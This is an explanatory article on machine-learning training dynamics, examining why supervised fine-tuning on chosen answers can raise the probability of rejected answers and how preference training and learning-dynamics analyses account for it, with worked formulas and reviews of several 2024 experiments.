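# Why supervised fine-tuning can raise the probability of undesired responses, and how preference training counteracts it

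## What does it mean for training to raise the probability of an undesired response?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in making a chatbot. Developers take a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers, so that it becomes more likely to give similar ones. This training can also raise the probability of bad answers to the same questions, including answers that appear nowhere in the training data. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) reported this effect in a small model and proposed a training method to counter it. Preference training, which usually comes after SFT, uses both good and bad answers and makes the bad ones less likely.

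People use "more probable" to mean at least three different things, and how much the effect matters depends on which one they mean.

### From tokens to the probability of a response

A language model reads and writes text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it takes the text so far and computes one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

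$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first logit rises to 3 and the others stay the same, the probabilities become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Probabilities always sum to one (these figures are rounded), so one token's probability can rise only if another's falls.

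To write a response, the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product with one factor per token, each factor depending on the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π stands for the model, *T* for the number of tokens in the response, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens that precede token *t*. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. A hundred-token response has a probability too small to read easily, so researchers take its natural logarithm, called the log-probability, which turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. The log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the response.

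Some authors divide this sum by the number of tokens to get an average, which makes responses of different lengths easier to compare. Hong and colleagues define their method on the average, while direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method for training directly on preferences, uses the sum.

The loss in SFT, the number that training tries to make small, is the negative log-likelihood of the example response *y\**:

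$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

This is the standard form, and *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) uses it for a model that learns from expert solutions to physics problems. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to make the example's next token more probable, given the prompt and the example's earlier tokens. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that pretraining uses the same loss. The main differences are the data and the masking, which removes the prompt's tokens from the sum so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions.

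No response other than *y\** has a term of its own in this formula. What happens to all the others is a side effect.

### A pair of answers, and the order of training

Each prompt in a preference dataset has two responses, one that a judge preferred (the chosen response) and one that the judge did not (the rejected response). In an example from Lambert, someone writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One reply tells them they will be fine and should run through the slides, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges that the situation is stressful, suggests a single practice run with one or two main points in mind, and tells them to rest. Labeling the warm reply as chosen and the blunt one as rejected makes them a preference pair.

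Both replies are written in short, conversational English to the same worried person, and both recommend practice and rest. The blunt one contains nothing false or dangerous. Most of what a model must learn to write the warm reply (answer the person, stay on the subject, give advice) would also help it write the blunt one.

The pair also shows why it matters whether a log-probability is a sum over tokens or an average per token. Suppose the warm reply has 60 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5, and the blunt reply has 30 tokens with an average of −2.0. The sums are −90 and −60, so the blunt reply is more probable as a complete string by a factor of *e*³⁰, even though the warm reply has the higher average log-probability per token. Both measures are valid, but papers that report different ones must be compared with care.

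*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to obtain the responses in such a dataset. Developers can sample two candidates from the model itself and have people or another AI system rate them, which gives on-policy data. Or they can take both responses from an existing collection, which gives off-policy data.

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge quantity of text, mostly from the web. It can then continue a document, but it does not reliably answer a question. SFT teaches it the question-and-answer format and some basic skills. Preference training then uses pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. In the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, developers first trained a separate reward model to score responses as human judges would, then used reinforcement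 learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the model directly on those pairs.

Later training recipes have more stages. Lambert describes an added stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and says that by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of training. In most recipes, SFT still comes before preference training.

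The effect is easy to observe because developers often run SFT on the chosen responses from the same dataset that they will later use for preference training. SFT doesn't use the rejected responses, so a researcher can track their probability as SFT proceeds and know that any change happened without training on them.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that SFT "makes bad responses more probable" may mean that the log-probability of a particular rejected response has risen. To measure this, a researcher feeds the fixed text of the response through the model, without having it generate anything, and adds up the log-probabilities of the successive tokens.

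They may instead mean that the preference margin has shrunk. The margin is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

$$m = \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi(y_r \mid x)$$

Or they may mean that the model now behaves badly more often. This is a claim about sampling. To test it, one has the model write many responses and has someone judge them. In symbols, the quantity is the total probability of the whole set *B* of bad responses, which no one can add up term by term:

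$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_{y \in B} \pi(y \mid x)$$

Users care about the last of these, but papers often report the first two, which take less compute. The three can move in different directions. For example, suppose the chosen response in a pair starts at a log-probability of −120 and the rejected response starts at −130.

| Situation | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −120 | −130 | 10 |
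| Both rise, the chosen one faster | −80 | −110 | 30 |
| Both rise, the rejected one faster | −112 | −110 | −2 |
| Both fall, the rejected one faster | −140 | −180 | 40 |

If the chosen response climbs to −80 while the rejected one climbs to −110, the rejected response has become more probable and the margin has tripled. Whether this looks like a problem or a success depends on whether a paper plots only the rejected response or only the margin. The margin shrinks only when the rejected response gains more than the chosen one. Razin et al. and Lambert both note that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, and the margin widens because the rejected response drops further.

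Training can raise the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, even though the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one. These are only two of a vast number of possible strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens. Both responses can become more likely while others become less likely, for instance the rambling continuations that a pretrained model would otherwise produce.

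### What a rise from −130 to −110 does and does not imply

The rejected response whose log-probability rises from −130 to −110 becomes about 485 million times as probable, but its probability only goes from roughly 3.5 × 10⁻⁵⁷ to roughly 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. If we drew a trillion responses from the trained model, the chance of seeing this exact response would still be less than 2 in 10³⁶, so the rise by itself makes no practical difference.

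A rise in the probability of this blunt reply matters because the model has probably also become more likely to produce thousands of slight variations on it, which together could make up a real share of what users see. Researchers have little choice but to generalize from a few responses in this way. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others, calls it infeasible to observe every possible response and instead tracks 14 representative types per prompt.

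How good a sign is it? Let *C* be the class of cold, dismissive replies to the panicking speaker. The probability of our particular reply is the probability that the model writes something in *C*, times the probability that it picks this wording given that it does:

$$\log \pi(y_r \mid x) = \log P(C \mid x) + \log P(y_r \mid C, x)$$

A rise of 20 in the log-probability must come from one or both of these terms. If cold replies already made up 1% of what the model wrote, their share can grow at most a hundredfold, adding at most 4.6 to the log-probability. At least 15.4 of the 20 must then come from the other term, which means that replies worded like this one have become more likely relative to cold replies worded differently.

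The class can even become less probable while the individual reply becomes more probable. If fine-tuning cuts the share of cold replies from 40% to 10%, the first term falls by about 1.4, but the log-probability of the given reply still rises by 20 if the second term gains 21.4. SFT could plausibly have this effect. Before training, the model's cold replies might have taken the form of forum posts, lists or half-finished dialogues. Afterwards they look like the short conversational answers in the dataset. Our blunt reply has that form, so its log-probability rises steeply even though the chatbot has become kinder.

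So a rising log-probability is a good reason to sample from the model, but it can't replace sampling. A widening margin is no more reliable. For example, a model might have only three possible replies to a dangerous request: a polite refusal (chosen) at 70%, a curt refusal (rejected) at 10%, and a harmful answer at 20%. Preference training changes these to 30%, 0.1% and 69.9%. The margin grows from about 1.9 to 5.7 even though the model now gives the harmful answer about 70% of the time, because the margin only compares the chosen and rejected responses.

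Something similar happened when Razin and colleagues trained Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs to make it refuse unsafe requests. The share of unsafe requests it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

### What counts as undesired

The blunt reply about the presentation is undesired only in its manner. Hong and colleagues mostly use the word in this sense, to describe undesired generation styles. Other authors mean a wrong answer to a problem, an invented fact, or a reply that helps someone do harm. There is no reason to assume that one explanation covers all of these.

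SFT can raise the probability of a wrong solution while making the model less likely to make the error it contains. Suppose a wrong solution differs from the correct one only in its last token, which gives the result. If SFT raises the log-probability of each of the 49 shared tokens from −1.3 to −1.1 and lowers that of the wrong final token from −3 to −5, the log-probability of the whole wrong solution rises by 9.8 − 2 = 7.8. Yet a model that has reached the last step now writes the wrong result about 0.7% of the time, down from 5%. A difference in style runs through the entire response, so there is usually no single token that separates the undesired response from the desired one.

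Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, suggest that a fine-tuned model may invent facts by answering one question with phrases or facts it learned from the answer to another. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, which develops the same analysis, offers this explanation for only one type of invented fact and says that other types may have different origins.

Harmful replies are even harder to fit into a single explanation. The blunt reply and the warm one are similar, which suggests how training on one might raise the probability of the other. But instructions for making a weapon are unlike almost anything in a dataset of customer-service answers, for example. If training on such a dataset makes a model more likely to give those instructions, similarity between good and bad answers is probably not the whole reason.

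## What have experiments measured when a model is trained only on good answers?

In 2024, three research groups took pairs of good and bad answers, ran SFT on only the good ones, and tracked the log-probability of the bad ones. All three found that the bad answers became more probable, at least early in training. The results differed in how long the rise lasted and how much more probable the good answers became than the bad ones.

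### Rejected responses rise along with the chosen ones

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, an open model from Meta with 350 million parameters, on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the better of two replies by an AI assistant. They trained the model on the chosen replies alone and recorded the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies in each training batch. Both log-probabilities rose together over about 15,000 training steps, and that of the rejected replies was sometimes higher.

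The plotted log-probabilities run from about −2.5 to −2.2, which makes sense only as an average per token, because a sum of −2.5 would mean that the model wrote that exact reply one time in twelve. The rise of 0.3 lifts the typical probability of a token only from about 8% to 11%, but over a 100-token reply it adds 30 to the summed log-probability, more than the rise from −130 to −110 discussed earlier.

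The crossings are weak evidence that SFT reversed any preference the model had before, because when two lines run this close together, the mix of conversations in a batch can determine which is higher. The plot better supports the more modest conclusion that after thousands of steps on chosen replies, the model still gave chosen and rejected replies nearly the same probability per token.

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a model 200 times larger, using problems whose answers are clearly right or wrong. They started with Llama-2-70B-chat, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with about 7,500 for training. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem. A solution counted as correct if its final number matched the answer key, regardless of the reasoning.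 Pang and colleagues then made up to ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response, or roughly 55,000 to 60,000 pairs in total.

During SFT on the correct solutions, the summed log-probabilities of the incorrect ones also rose and stayed close to those of the correct ones. Hong and colleagues had suggested that part of the rise in their experiment came from the model adapting to dialogue. That can hardly explain the rise here, because Llama-2-70B-chat was already a chat model and had generated the incorrect solutions itself.

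In a second run, Pang and colleagues trained the same starting model on GSM8K's human-written solutions while tracking the pairs from the first run. The gap in probability between correct and incorrect solutions was slightly larger than in the first run, but the probability of the correct ones barely rose. The model had written most of those correct solutions itself, so their wording differed from the training text. SFT apparently makes a solution more likely when it resembles the training text, not merely when it is correct.

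### More kinds of response, over a longer run

Ren and Sutherland tracked many more types of response. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 examples drawn at random from HH-RLHF and, in a separate set of runs, 5,000 from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions with answers rated by an AI model. For 500 of the training prompts, they prepared a fixed list of responses. Every 25 updates, they measured the summed log-probability of each type of response, averaged over the prompts. The main run lasted about six epochs, or passes through the same 5,000 examples.

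In one of the tracked conversations, someone asks how to get cigarette odor out of a room. The chosen reply mentions the smell and asks what happened. The rejected reply invites the person to describe their situation and offers more help. The list also includes ChatGPT's rewordings of both replies, good answers to unrelated questions, an English sentence about a purple cat dancing under a starry sky, and the words of the chosen reply in random order.

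The log-probability of the chosen responses rose throughout training, from about −130 to −90. That of the rejected responses rose slightly and then fell, even though the training loss did not directly lower it. Reworded versions of the chosen response, random English sentences, and good answers to questions from outside the training set also rose and then fell. Scrambled text fell from beginning to end, so the early rise extended to ordinary English, even when it was unrelated to the question, but not to every string of words.

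Ren and Sutherland measured the probability the model gave to good answers from other training questions as replies to the wrong prompt. This probability, by contrast, kept rising, though more slowly than that of the right answer. The model was also training on those answers, paired with their own questions.

Ren and Sutherland supported these curves with two checks. They repeated the measurements on prompts that the model had never trained on, and the upward pull was generally weaker there, as expected if it comes from the training examples. They also trained one Pythia model on the rejected responses instead. Normally the probability of the reworded chosen responses rose more or fell less than that of the reworded rejected ones, but in this run the order reversed. The difference therefore depends on which response the model trains on, and can't come only from rejected responses being written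 in a way that models assign low probability to.

### Does the later fall contradict the earlier results?

The three experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Hong and colleagues | Pang and colleagues | Ren and Sutherland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 350 million | 70 billion | 410 million to 2.8 billion |
| Source of the pairs | Existing dataset (HH-RLHF) | Mostly the model's own solutions | Existing datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback) |
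| Log-probability | Average per token | Sum | Sum |
| Training | About 15,000 steps | Probably 5,000 steps or fewer | About six passes over 5,000 examples |
| Rejected responses | Rose | Rose | Rose slightly, then fell |
| Margin | Stayed small | Stayed small | Widened |

The choice between sums and averages probably doesn't explain the fall. A fixed response has a fixed number of tokens, so its sum and average always move in the same direction. Across a whole set, sums give long responses more weight, but this mostly affects the size of a change. Model size doesn't explain the fall either. The smallest Pythia model is about as large as OPT-350M, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports consistent trends in models from 410 million to 3 billion parameters. The dataset isn't the reason either, since the fall also appears on HH-RLHF, which Hong and colleagues used.

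The difference in training steps is the opposite of what would explain the two papers' different results. Ren and Sutherland made six passes over 5,000 examples in batches of four, which is 7,500 updates, half as many as Hong and colleagues plotted.

Repetition is the most plausible remaining difference. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the model saw the same answer to the same prompt about six times, so training could keep making that exact wording more probable at the expense of everything else. Hong and colleagues trained the SFT models in their later comparisons for a single pass over the chosen responses. If they did the same in this experiment, each batch contained new conversations, and the model had no chance to memorize one reply while making similar replies less probable. Pang and colleagues capped their main training runs at 5,000 steps of 16 pairs, less than one and a half passes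 over the data, and their SFT runs were probably of similar length. Their data could also include as many as ten correct solutions to the same problem.

On this reading, the first two results cover only the early part of training, and the later fall is what happens as training continues. This is still an inference. A direct test would train OPT-350M or Llama-2-70B-chat for six passes over a small dataset and track the probabilities of a fixed list of rejected responses throughout. If those probabilities kept rising, repetition would be the wrong explanation.

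The fall is also no reason to think that longer SFT solves the problem. As the model fit its 5,000 training answers more closely, reworded versions of the good answers became less probable too. Training can make every alternative to the training text less probable without teaching the model which alternatives are bad.

### Few replications, and none on current large models

Few published studies have tried to repeat these measurements. The closest is *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), which applies Ren and Sutherland's approach to computer code. It trains DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (0.5 and 1.5 billion) for several epochs and tracks preferred and dispreferred programs every 100 updates. In the experiments on code correctness, it also tracks programs similar to each. The trends agreed with Ren and Sutherland's. This extends the result to code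 and to somewhat newer models, but the models are no larger.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, ran a related test on a larger model and found that wrong answers did not become more likely. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, for one epoch on 6,615 school science questions from a benchmark called ARC, each paired with its correct answer. They then measured how the log-likelihood per character had changed for different answers to questions from the test set. The correct answers became more likely. The most likely wrong answers became only slightly less likely, and text from an unrelated benchmark also became less likely.

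Hamdan and Yuret's result is weaker evidence against a shared rise than it seems. The answers in ARC are often only a few words long. For example, "table salt" and "salt water", the right answer and a wrong answer to a question about compounds, have little tone or structure that a model could learn from one and apply to the other. In the accuracy tests, each question also came after 25 solved examples, so the model could pick up the answer format from the prompt even without SFT. If much of the rise in the other experiments came from learning how answers in the dataset look, this setup would be unlikely to show it.

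Accuracy in these experiments is the share of questions on which the correct option has a higher likelihood per character than every wrong one, which means its margin over the best wrong option is positive. On ARC, accuracy rose from 60% to 66%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation for a description of an everyday activity, SFT on correct answers slightly lowered the accuracy of two models that had already been through instruction training, Mistral-7B-Instruct (from 84.6% to 83.6%) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (from 73.1% to 72.5%). The losses are small, but they show that training on correct answers doesn't reliably widen the margin over wrong ones.

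The models in these studies all date from 2024 or earlier, and the only one with more than 7 billion parameters is Llama-2-70B-chat, from 2023. It is not known whether the curves look the same in today's much larger models.

### How often does the model actually give bad answers?

In the preprint of their paper, Hong and colleagues wrote that SFT makes a model more likely to generate tokens in undesirable styles. Their curves only track the probability of existing replies, so they don't test this claim.

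The math experiment gives good reason to distinguish the probability of particular wrong solutions from the share of problems a model gets wrong. Llama-2-70B-chat solved 55.6% of the GSM8K test problems before SFT, 65.2% after training on its own correct solutions, and 63.5% after training on the human-written ones. When it trained on its own solutions, the share of wrong answers fell from 44.4% to 34.8% while the tracked wrong solutions became more probable.

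The two measurements aren't perfectly comparable, because Pang and colleagues tracked log-probabilities on training problems but measured accuracy on test problems, where the model always took the most likely next token instead of sampling. If sampled errors on the training problems fell by a similar proportion, wrong solutions as a class would have lost about a fifth of their total probability. The tracked wrong solutions could then have become more likely only because the remaining wrong solutions had come to look more like them, as with the cold replies in the earlier example.

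Another clue comes from an experiment that Ren and Sutherland designed for a different purpose. They fine-tuned one model for two epochs on chosen responses only and a second model for two epochs on both chosen and rejected responses, which made the rejected ones far more probable than ordinary SFT does. Then they had ChatGPT and Claude compare the two models' replies. The model trained on rejected responses won about 47% of the comparisons with either judge, where 50% would mean no difference. Since the judges rated its replies only slightly worse, the much smaller rise that ordinary SFT causes as a side effect probably matters even less for this kind of data. Ren and Sutherland describe the rejected responses in their datasets as less preferred but still reasonable, like the offer of more help to the person with the smoky room. If the rejected responses had been false or dangerous, the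 same training could have done far more harm.

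## Why does training on a good answer also raise similar bad ones?

Hong and colleagues attribute the rise to the SFT loss, cross-entropy, which can be written as a sum over the whole vocabulary at each position. The sum multiplies each token's log-probability by 1 if it is the example's next token and by 0 otherwise, so all other tokens drop out. They conclude that the loss does not directly penalize the logits of those tokens, and that nothing keeps the rejected response's probability from rising along with the chosen one's.

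The missing penalty can't fully explain why the rejected response becomes more likely, because it accounts at most for the response not becoming less likely. The claim about individual tokens is also wrong, as a short calculation shows.

### What the loss does to the other tokens

Take a single position where the example's next token is token *k*. Writing out the softmax gives the loss at that position in terms of the logits:

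$$L = -\log p_k = -z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The logits of all the other tokens are still there, inside the sum on the right. Differentiating with respect to any logit $z_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the example's token and 0 for every other token. The list of these zeros and a single one is called a one-hot label, so the gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. Training moves against the gradient. It raises the logit of the example's token in proportion to $1 - p_k$, and it lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability.

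With the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first token is the right one, the gradient is −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. One step of size 1, taken directly on the logits, changes them to about 2.33, 0.76 and −0.09, and the probabilities become 0.77, 0.16 and 0.07. Both wrong tokens become less likely, although the loss has no separate term for either.

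However, a token's probability can rise even when its logit falls. Suppose that after a question, a pretrained model assigns 90% probability to a token that would start a second question, 5% to the first word of a friendly reply and 5% to the first word of a curt one. After one SFT step of the same size on the friendly reply, the three probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The curt word's logit fell by only 0.05, while the dominant token's fell by 0.9, so the curt word gained part of the probability that the dominant token lost.

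The update that Ren and Sutherland write out for a simple classifier implies a general rule. For a small step of size η, the log-probability of a wrong token *i* changes by roughly

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \eta \Big( \sum_j p_j^2 - p_k - p_i \Big)$$

The sum of squares is an average of the probabilities, weighted by the probabilities themselves, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Once the example's token is the most probable, the bracket is negative and every wrong token becomes less probable. Before that point, unlikely wrong tokens can become more probable. This is one way an undesired reply can become more probable early in SFT, when the model still gives more probability to some other kind of text.

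Hong and colleagues are right in the narrower sense that the loss has no term for the rejected response as a whole. If a rejected response begins with the same words as the chosen one, SFT trains directly on that shared opening and makes it more probable. Where the two responses first differ, SFT lowers the logit of the rejected token. After that point, the rejected tokens follow other rejected tokens. SFT never computes their probabilities because it only feeds the model the chosen text, so those probabilities can change only as a side effect of training on that text.

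### Two answers that open in the same style

A good and a bad answer might open in the same style and then diverge. If the model uses that style with probability 0.1 before training, and then continues to each answer with probability 0.5, each answer has a probability of 0.05. If training on the good answer raises the probability of the style to 0.9 and that of the good continuation to 0.7, the probability of the bad answer also rises, to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

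| | Style | Good branch | Bad branch | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After some training | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| After more training | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The bad answer is now 5.4 times as likely as before. Its branch fell from 0.5 to 0.3, but the style became nine times as likely, rising to 0.9. The preference margin grew from 0 to about 0.85 because the good answer gained even more. With the style at 0.9, training would have had to cut the bad answer's branch below 0.056 to keep that answer from becoming more likely.

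Users would notice the rise in this example, because they would get the bad answer 27% of the time instead of 5%. Whether the model has become worse depends on what it wrote in the other 90% of cases before training. If that was mostly unusable text, the total share of undesired output has fallen from 95% to 37%, and the bad answer has replaced some of the other failures.

The last row shows the result of further training. The style can hardly become more likely, so nearly all further change happens at the fork, and the bad answer's probability drops back to about where it started. The example therefore reproduces the rise and later fall that Ren and Sutherland measured.

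This assumes that the model learns the style faster than it learns which branch to take. If both had started as simple two-way choices and been learned at the same rate from this one example, the good branch would have reached a probability of about 0.92 by the time the style reached 0.9, and the bad answer would have risen only from 0.05 to 0.07. There is good reason to expect a difference in speed in a real dataset, because every example can teach the model to write short, conversational replies, but perhaps only a handful bear on whether to reassure a nervous speaker or tell them to stop overthinking.

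### How one update reaches text outside the training set

Shared opening words can't explain the whole effect. In the conversation about cigarette odor, the chosen reply begins "You mentioned" and the rejected one begins "If you tell me". They differ from the first word, so if training adjusted the probability of each string of words separately, training on one reply would not raise the probability of the other.

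A language model has no such separate settings. It computes every probability from the same parameters, and changing them to make one reply more likely also changes the probabilities of other text. Ren and Sutherland break this effect into three parts. They ask how one training step on an example, $x_u$ with the correct token $y_u$, changes the model's predictions for some other input, $x_o$, that a researcher is observing:

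$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \, A(x_o) \, K(x_o, x_u) \, G(x_u, y_u)$$

The left side lists the change in log-probability for each vocabulary token. The learning rate η sets the step size. The remaining factors are easiest to follow from right to left, the order in which the update happens.

*G* is the error term, the gradient from the previous calculation:

$$G(x_u, y_u) = \pi(\cdot \mid x_u) - e_{y_u}$$

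Here $e_{y_u}$ is the one-hot label. *G* gives the direction and strength of the push at the training example. If the model already predicts the right token with near certainty, *G* is close to zero and the example changes the model very little.

*K* is the similarity term, which determines how much of that push reaches the observed input. Its full name is the empirical neural tangent kernel:

$$K(x_o, x_u) = \nabla_\theta z(x_o) \, \nabla_\theta z(x_u)^\top$$

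Here θ is the set of all the model's parameters, and $\nabla_\theta z$ gives how much each logit changes with a small change in each parameter. *K* is large if the logits for both inputs depend on the parameters in much the same way, and small if they depend on different parameters or their responses cancel out. When *K* is large, a training step on one input also changes the logits for the other. Two texts are "similar" in this sense when training on one changes the model's output on the other, which need not match a person's idea of similarity.

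*A* depends only on the model's current prediction for the observed input:

$$A(x_o) = I - \mathbf{1}\,\pi(\cdot \mid x_o)^\top$$

*A* converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change. If every logit rose by the same amount, the log-probabilities would not change, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits.

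A small example combines the three. Take the error from the three-token calculation, −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose a fifth of the push on each logit carries over to the same logit at another input, and the step size is again 1. The logits there change by about 0.067, −0.049 and −0.018. If the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 at that input, the weighted average change is −0.010. Subtracting this average from each logit's change gives changes in log-probability of about 0.077, −0.039 and −0.008. The first token becomes about 8% more likely at an input where the model never trained on it.

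Ren and Sutherland derive the formula by approximating the effect of a small step with a straight line and then applying the chain rule. The error is of order η², which is small for a single step at an ordinary learning rate. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, the neglected terms can matter over a long run, and the analysis leaves out momentum, a feature of common training methods that carries earlier updates over into later ones.

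For a language model, each "input" is a context, meaning the prompt plus the response tokens so far. A training response of 100 tokens supplies 100 contexts, each with its own error, and the change at any one position of an observed response is the sum of the effects from all 100. This decomposition works because SFT conditions on the tokens in the dataset rather than on tokens the model generates, so researchers know every context in advance.

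### A handwritten 4 and a handwritten 9

Ren and Sutherland first demonstrated the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a small network on an image of a 4 and looked at its predictions for other images. The probability of the label "4" rose for another 4, but it also rose for a 9, where "4" is the wrong answer. The prediction for a 0, which looks quite different, barely changed.

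Over many steps these small influences add up. Partway through training, the network gave images of a 4 an unusually high probability of being a 9, even though no 4 was labelled as a 9 in the training data. Other pairs, such as 3 and 5, showed the same pattern. The pattern gradually faded as training continued towards convergence, much as the probability of undesired responses rose and then fell in the language experiments.

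Language models may be even more prone to this spillover. A language model turns each context into a list of numbers, called its features, and then computes the logits from them. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits *K* into a part that measures how closely the features of two contexts align and a part that measures how similarly those features respond to changes in the parameters that produce them.

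The features of different samples were strongly aligned. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, and the average between samples was 0.606 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 in Qwen2.5-3B. The lowest values were 0.247 and 0.042 respectively, so no measured pair pointed in opposing directions.

The push from a training example is the error term with its sign reversed, and its only positive entry is the one for the trained token. The feature part of *K* multiplies the whole push by one number, and *A* then subtracts the same amount from every entry. So as long as the features don't point in opposing directions, the trained token gets the largest boost in every other context. Any distinction between contexts where the token fits and contexts where it doesn't has to come from the other part of the update.

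Tomihari derived this for reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own responses and a reward scales each update. The algebra doesn't depend on whether the model wrote the response, so the result should also apply to SFT, which can be treated as training on responses from a dataset with a constant positive reward. The similarity figures may differ in other models and at other stages of training.

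### Pull-up, push-down and the turn from one to the other

Ren and Sutherland describe the change in probability of any response the model wasn't trained on as the net result of two opposing pressures. Training on the chosen response pushes up the probability of similar responses, and the more similar they are, the stronger the push. It also pushes down the probability of every response except the chosen one, because probabilities must sum to one.

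The pull-up raises the probability of rejected responses because they answer the same prompt as the chosen response, in the same language and usually in the same tone, so many of their contexts resemble those in the chosen response. In one set of runs, Ren and Sutherland trained a model on ChatGPT's rewordings of the original replies. This raised the probability of other ChatGPT texts, even ones with a different meaning, more than it raised the probability of the original replies. Shared authorship apparently made the model treat texts as more similar than shared content did.

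Other comparisons are less clear about whether form or meaning matters more. Ren and Sutherland had ChatGPT write some versions of a reply that kept its meaning but changed the words, and others that kept its format but changed the meaning. The versions with the same format usually had higher probabilities, which they take as a sign that format may matter more during SFT. But a high probability can reflect how probable a text was before training. When they compared the curves for training prompts with those for unseen prompts, the difference was larger for the versions that kept the meaning, which suggests that training raised the probability of those versions more.

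The fact that the probabilities of all responses sum to one doesn't fully explain why training pushes some responses down. In the main run, the log-probability of the average chosen response rose to about −90, which is a probability of less than 1 in 10³⁹. If other responses lost only that much probability in total, the drop would be too small to see on any plot. The competition must happen between single tokens, whose probabilities are large enough that raising one can noticeably lower another.

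In the formula, the same *K* transfers both the boost for the trained token and the reduction for its competitors to a similar context. A response becomes more likely if its tokens are mostly ones that training favors in contexts like theirs, and less likely if they are mostly competitors. If *K* were zero, the response's probability would not change, so low similarity can't explain a steep fall.

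The probability of the scrambled replies fell from the beginning, even though they had the same vocabulary as the chosen reply. When Ren and Sutherland estimated the strength of the influence, training on normal language affected scrambled text considerably, especially late in training, and the effect was negative. They had expected *K* between normal and scrambled text to be very small, which would have left the push-down unopposed. A better explanation is that scrambled text is similar enough to normal text to be affected, but at almost every position it contains a word that competes with the one a fluent sentence would have.

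Ren and Sutherland use the error term, *G*, to explain why the probability of rejected responses rises and then falls. As the model fits the chosen responses, *G* shrinks, the upward pressure weakens, and the downward pressure becomes dominant. This explanation is incomplete because both pressures come from *G*. If *G* shrank equally everywhere, both would fade together and the probability curves would flatten instead of turning downward.

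The missing step is probably that *G* shrinks faster at some positions than at others. In the example with the shared style, the error on the right choice falls after some training from 0.9 to 0.1 for the style, but only from 0.5 to 0.3 for the branch. Early updates mostly teach what the two answers have in common, which makes both more likely, and later ones mostly teach what sets the good answer apart, which makes the bad one less likely. If the model then sees the same examples again, it can learn their exact wording, which makes every other wording less likely, good or bad.

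The timing of the peaks supports the role of similarity. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the probability of random English sentences generally began to fall before that of good answers to questions from outside the training set. The answers share the question-and-answer style of the training data, while the random sentences are mostly descriptions, so the answers would be expected to get a stronger upward pull and keep rising longer. The pull is also strong enough that answers the model is learning for other prompts keep rising in probability throughout, which may help explain some invented facts.

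### How stable is similarity during training?

The formula describes a single step, but SFT consists of thousands. To explain whole curves, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training. If a step on the chosen reply initially affects the rejected reply more than it affects a random sentence, the same should hold later on. Theoretical work often makes the stronger assumption that *K* itself hardly changes. This assumption is a good approximation for extremely wide networks trained with very small steps, but Ren and Sutherland think it may be too strong for fine-tuning language models.

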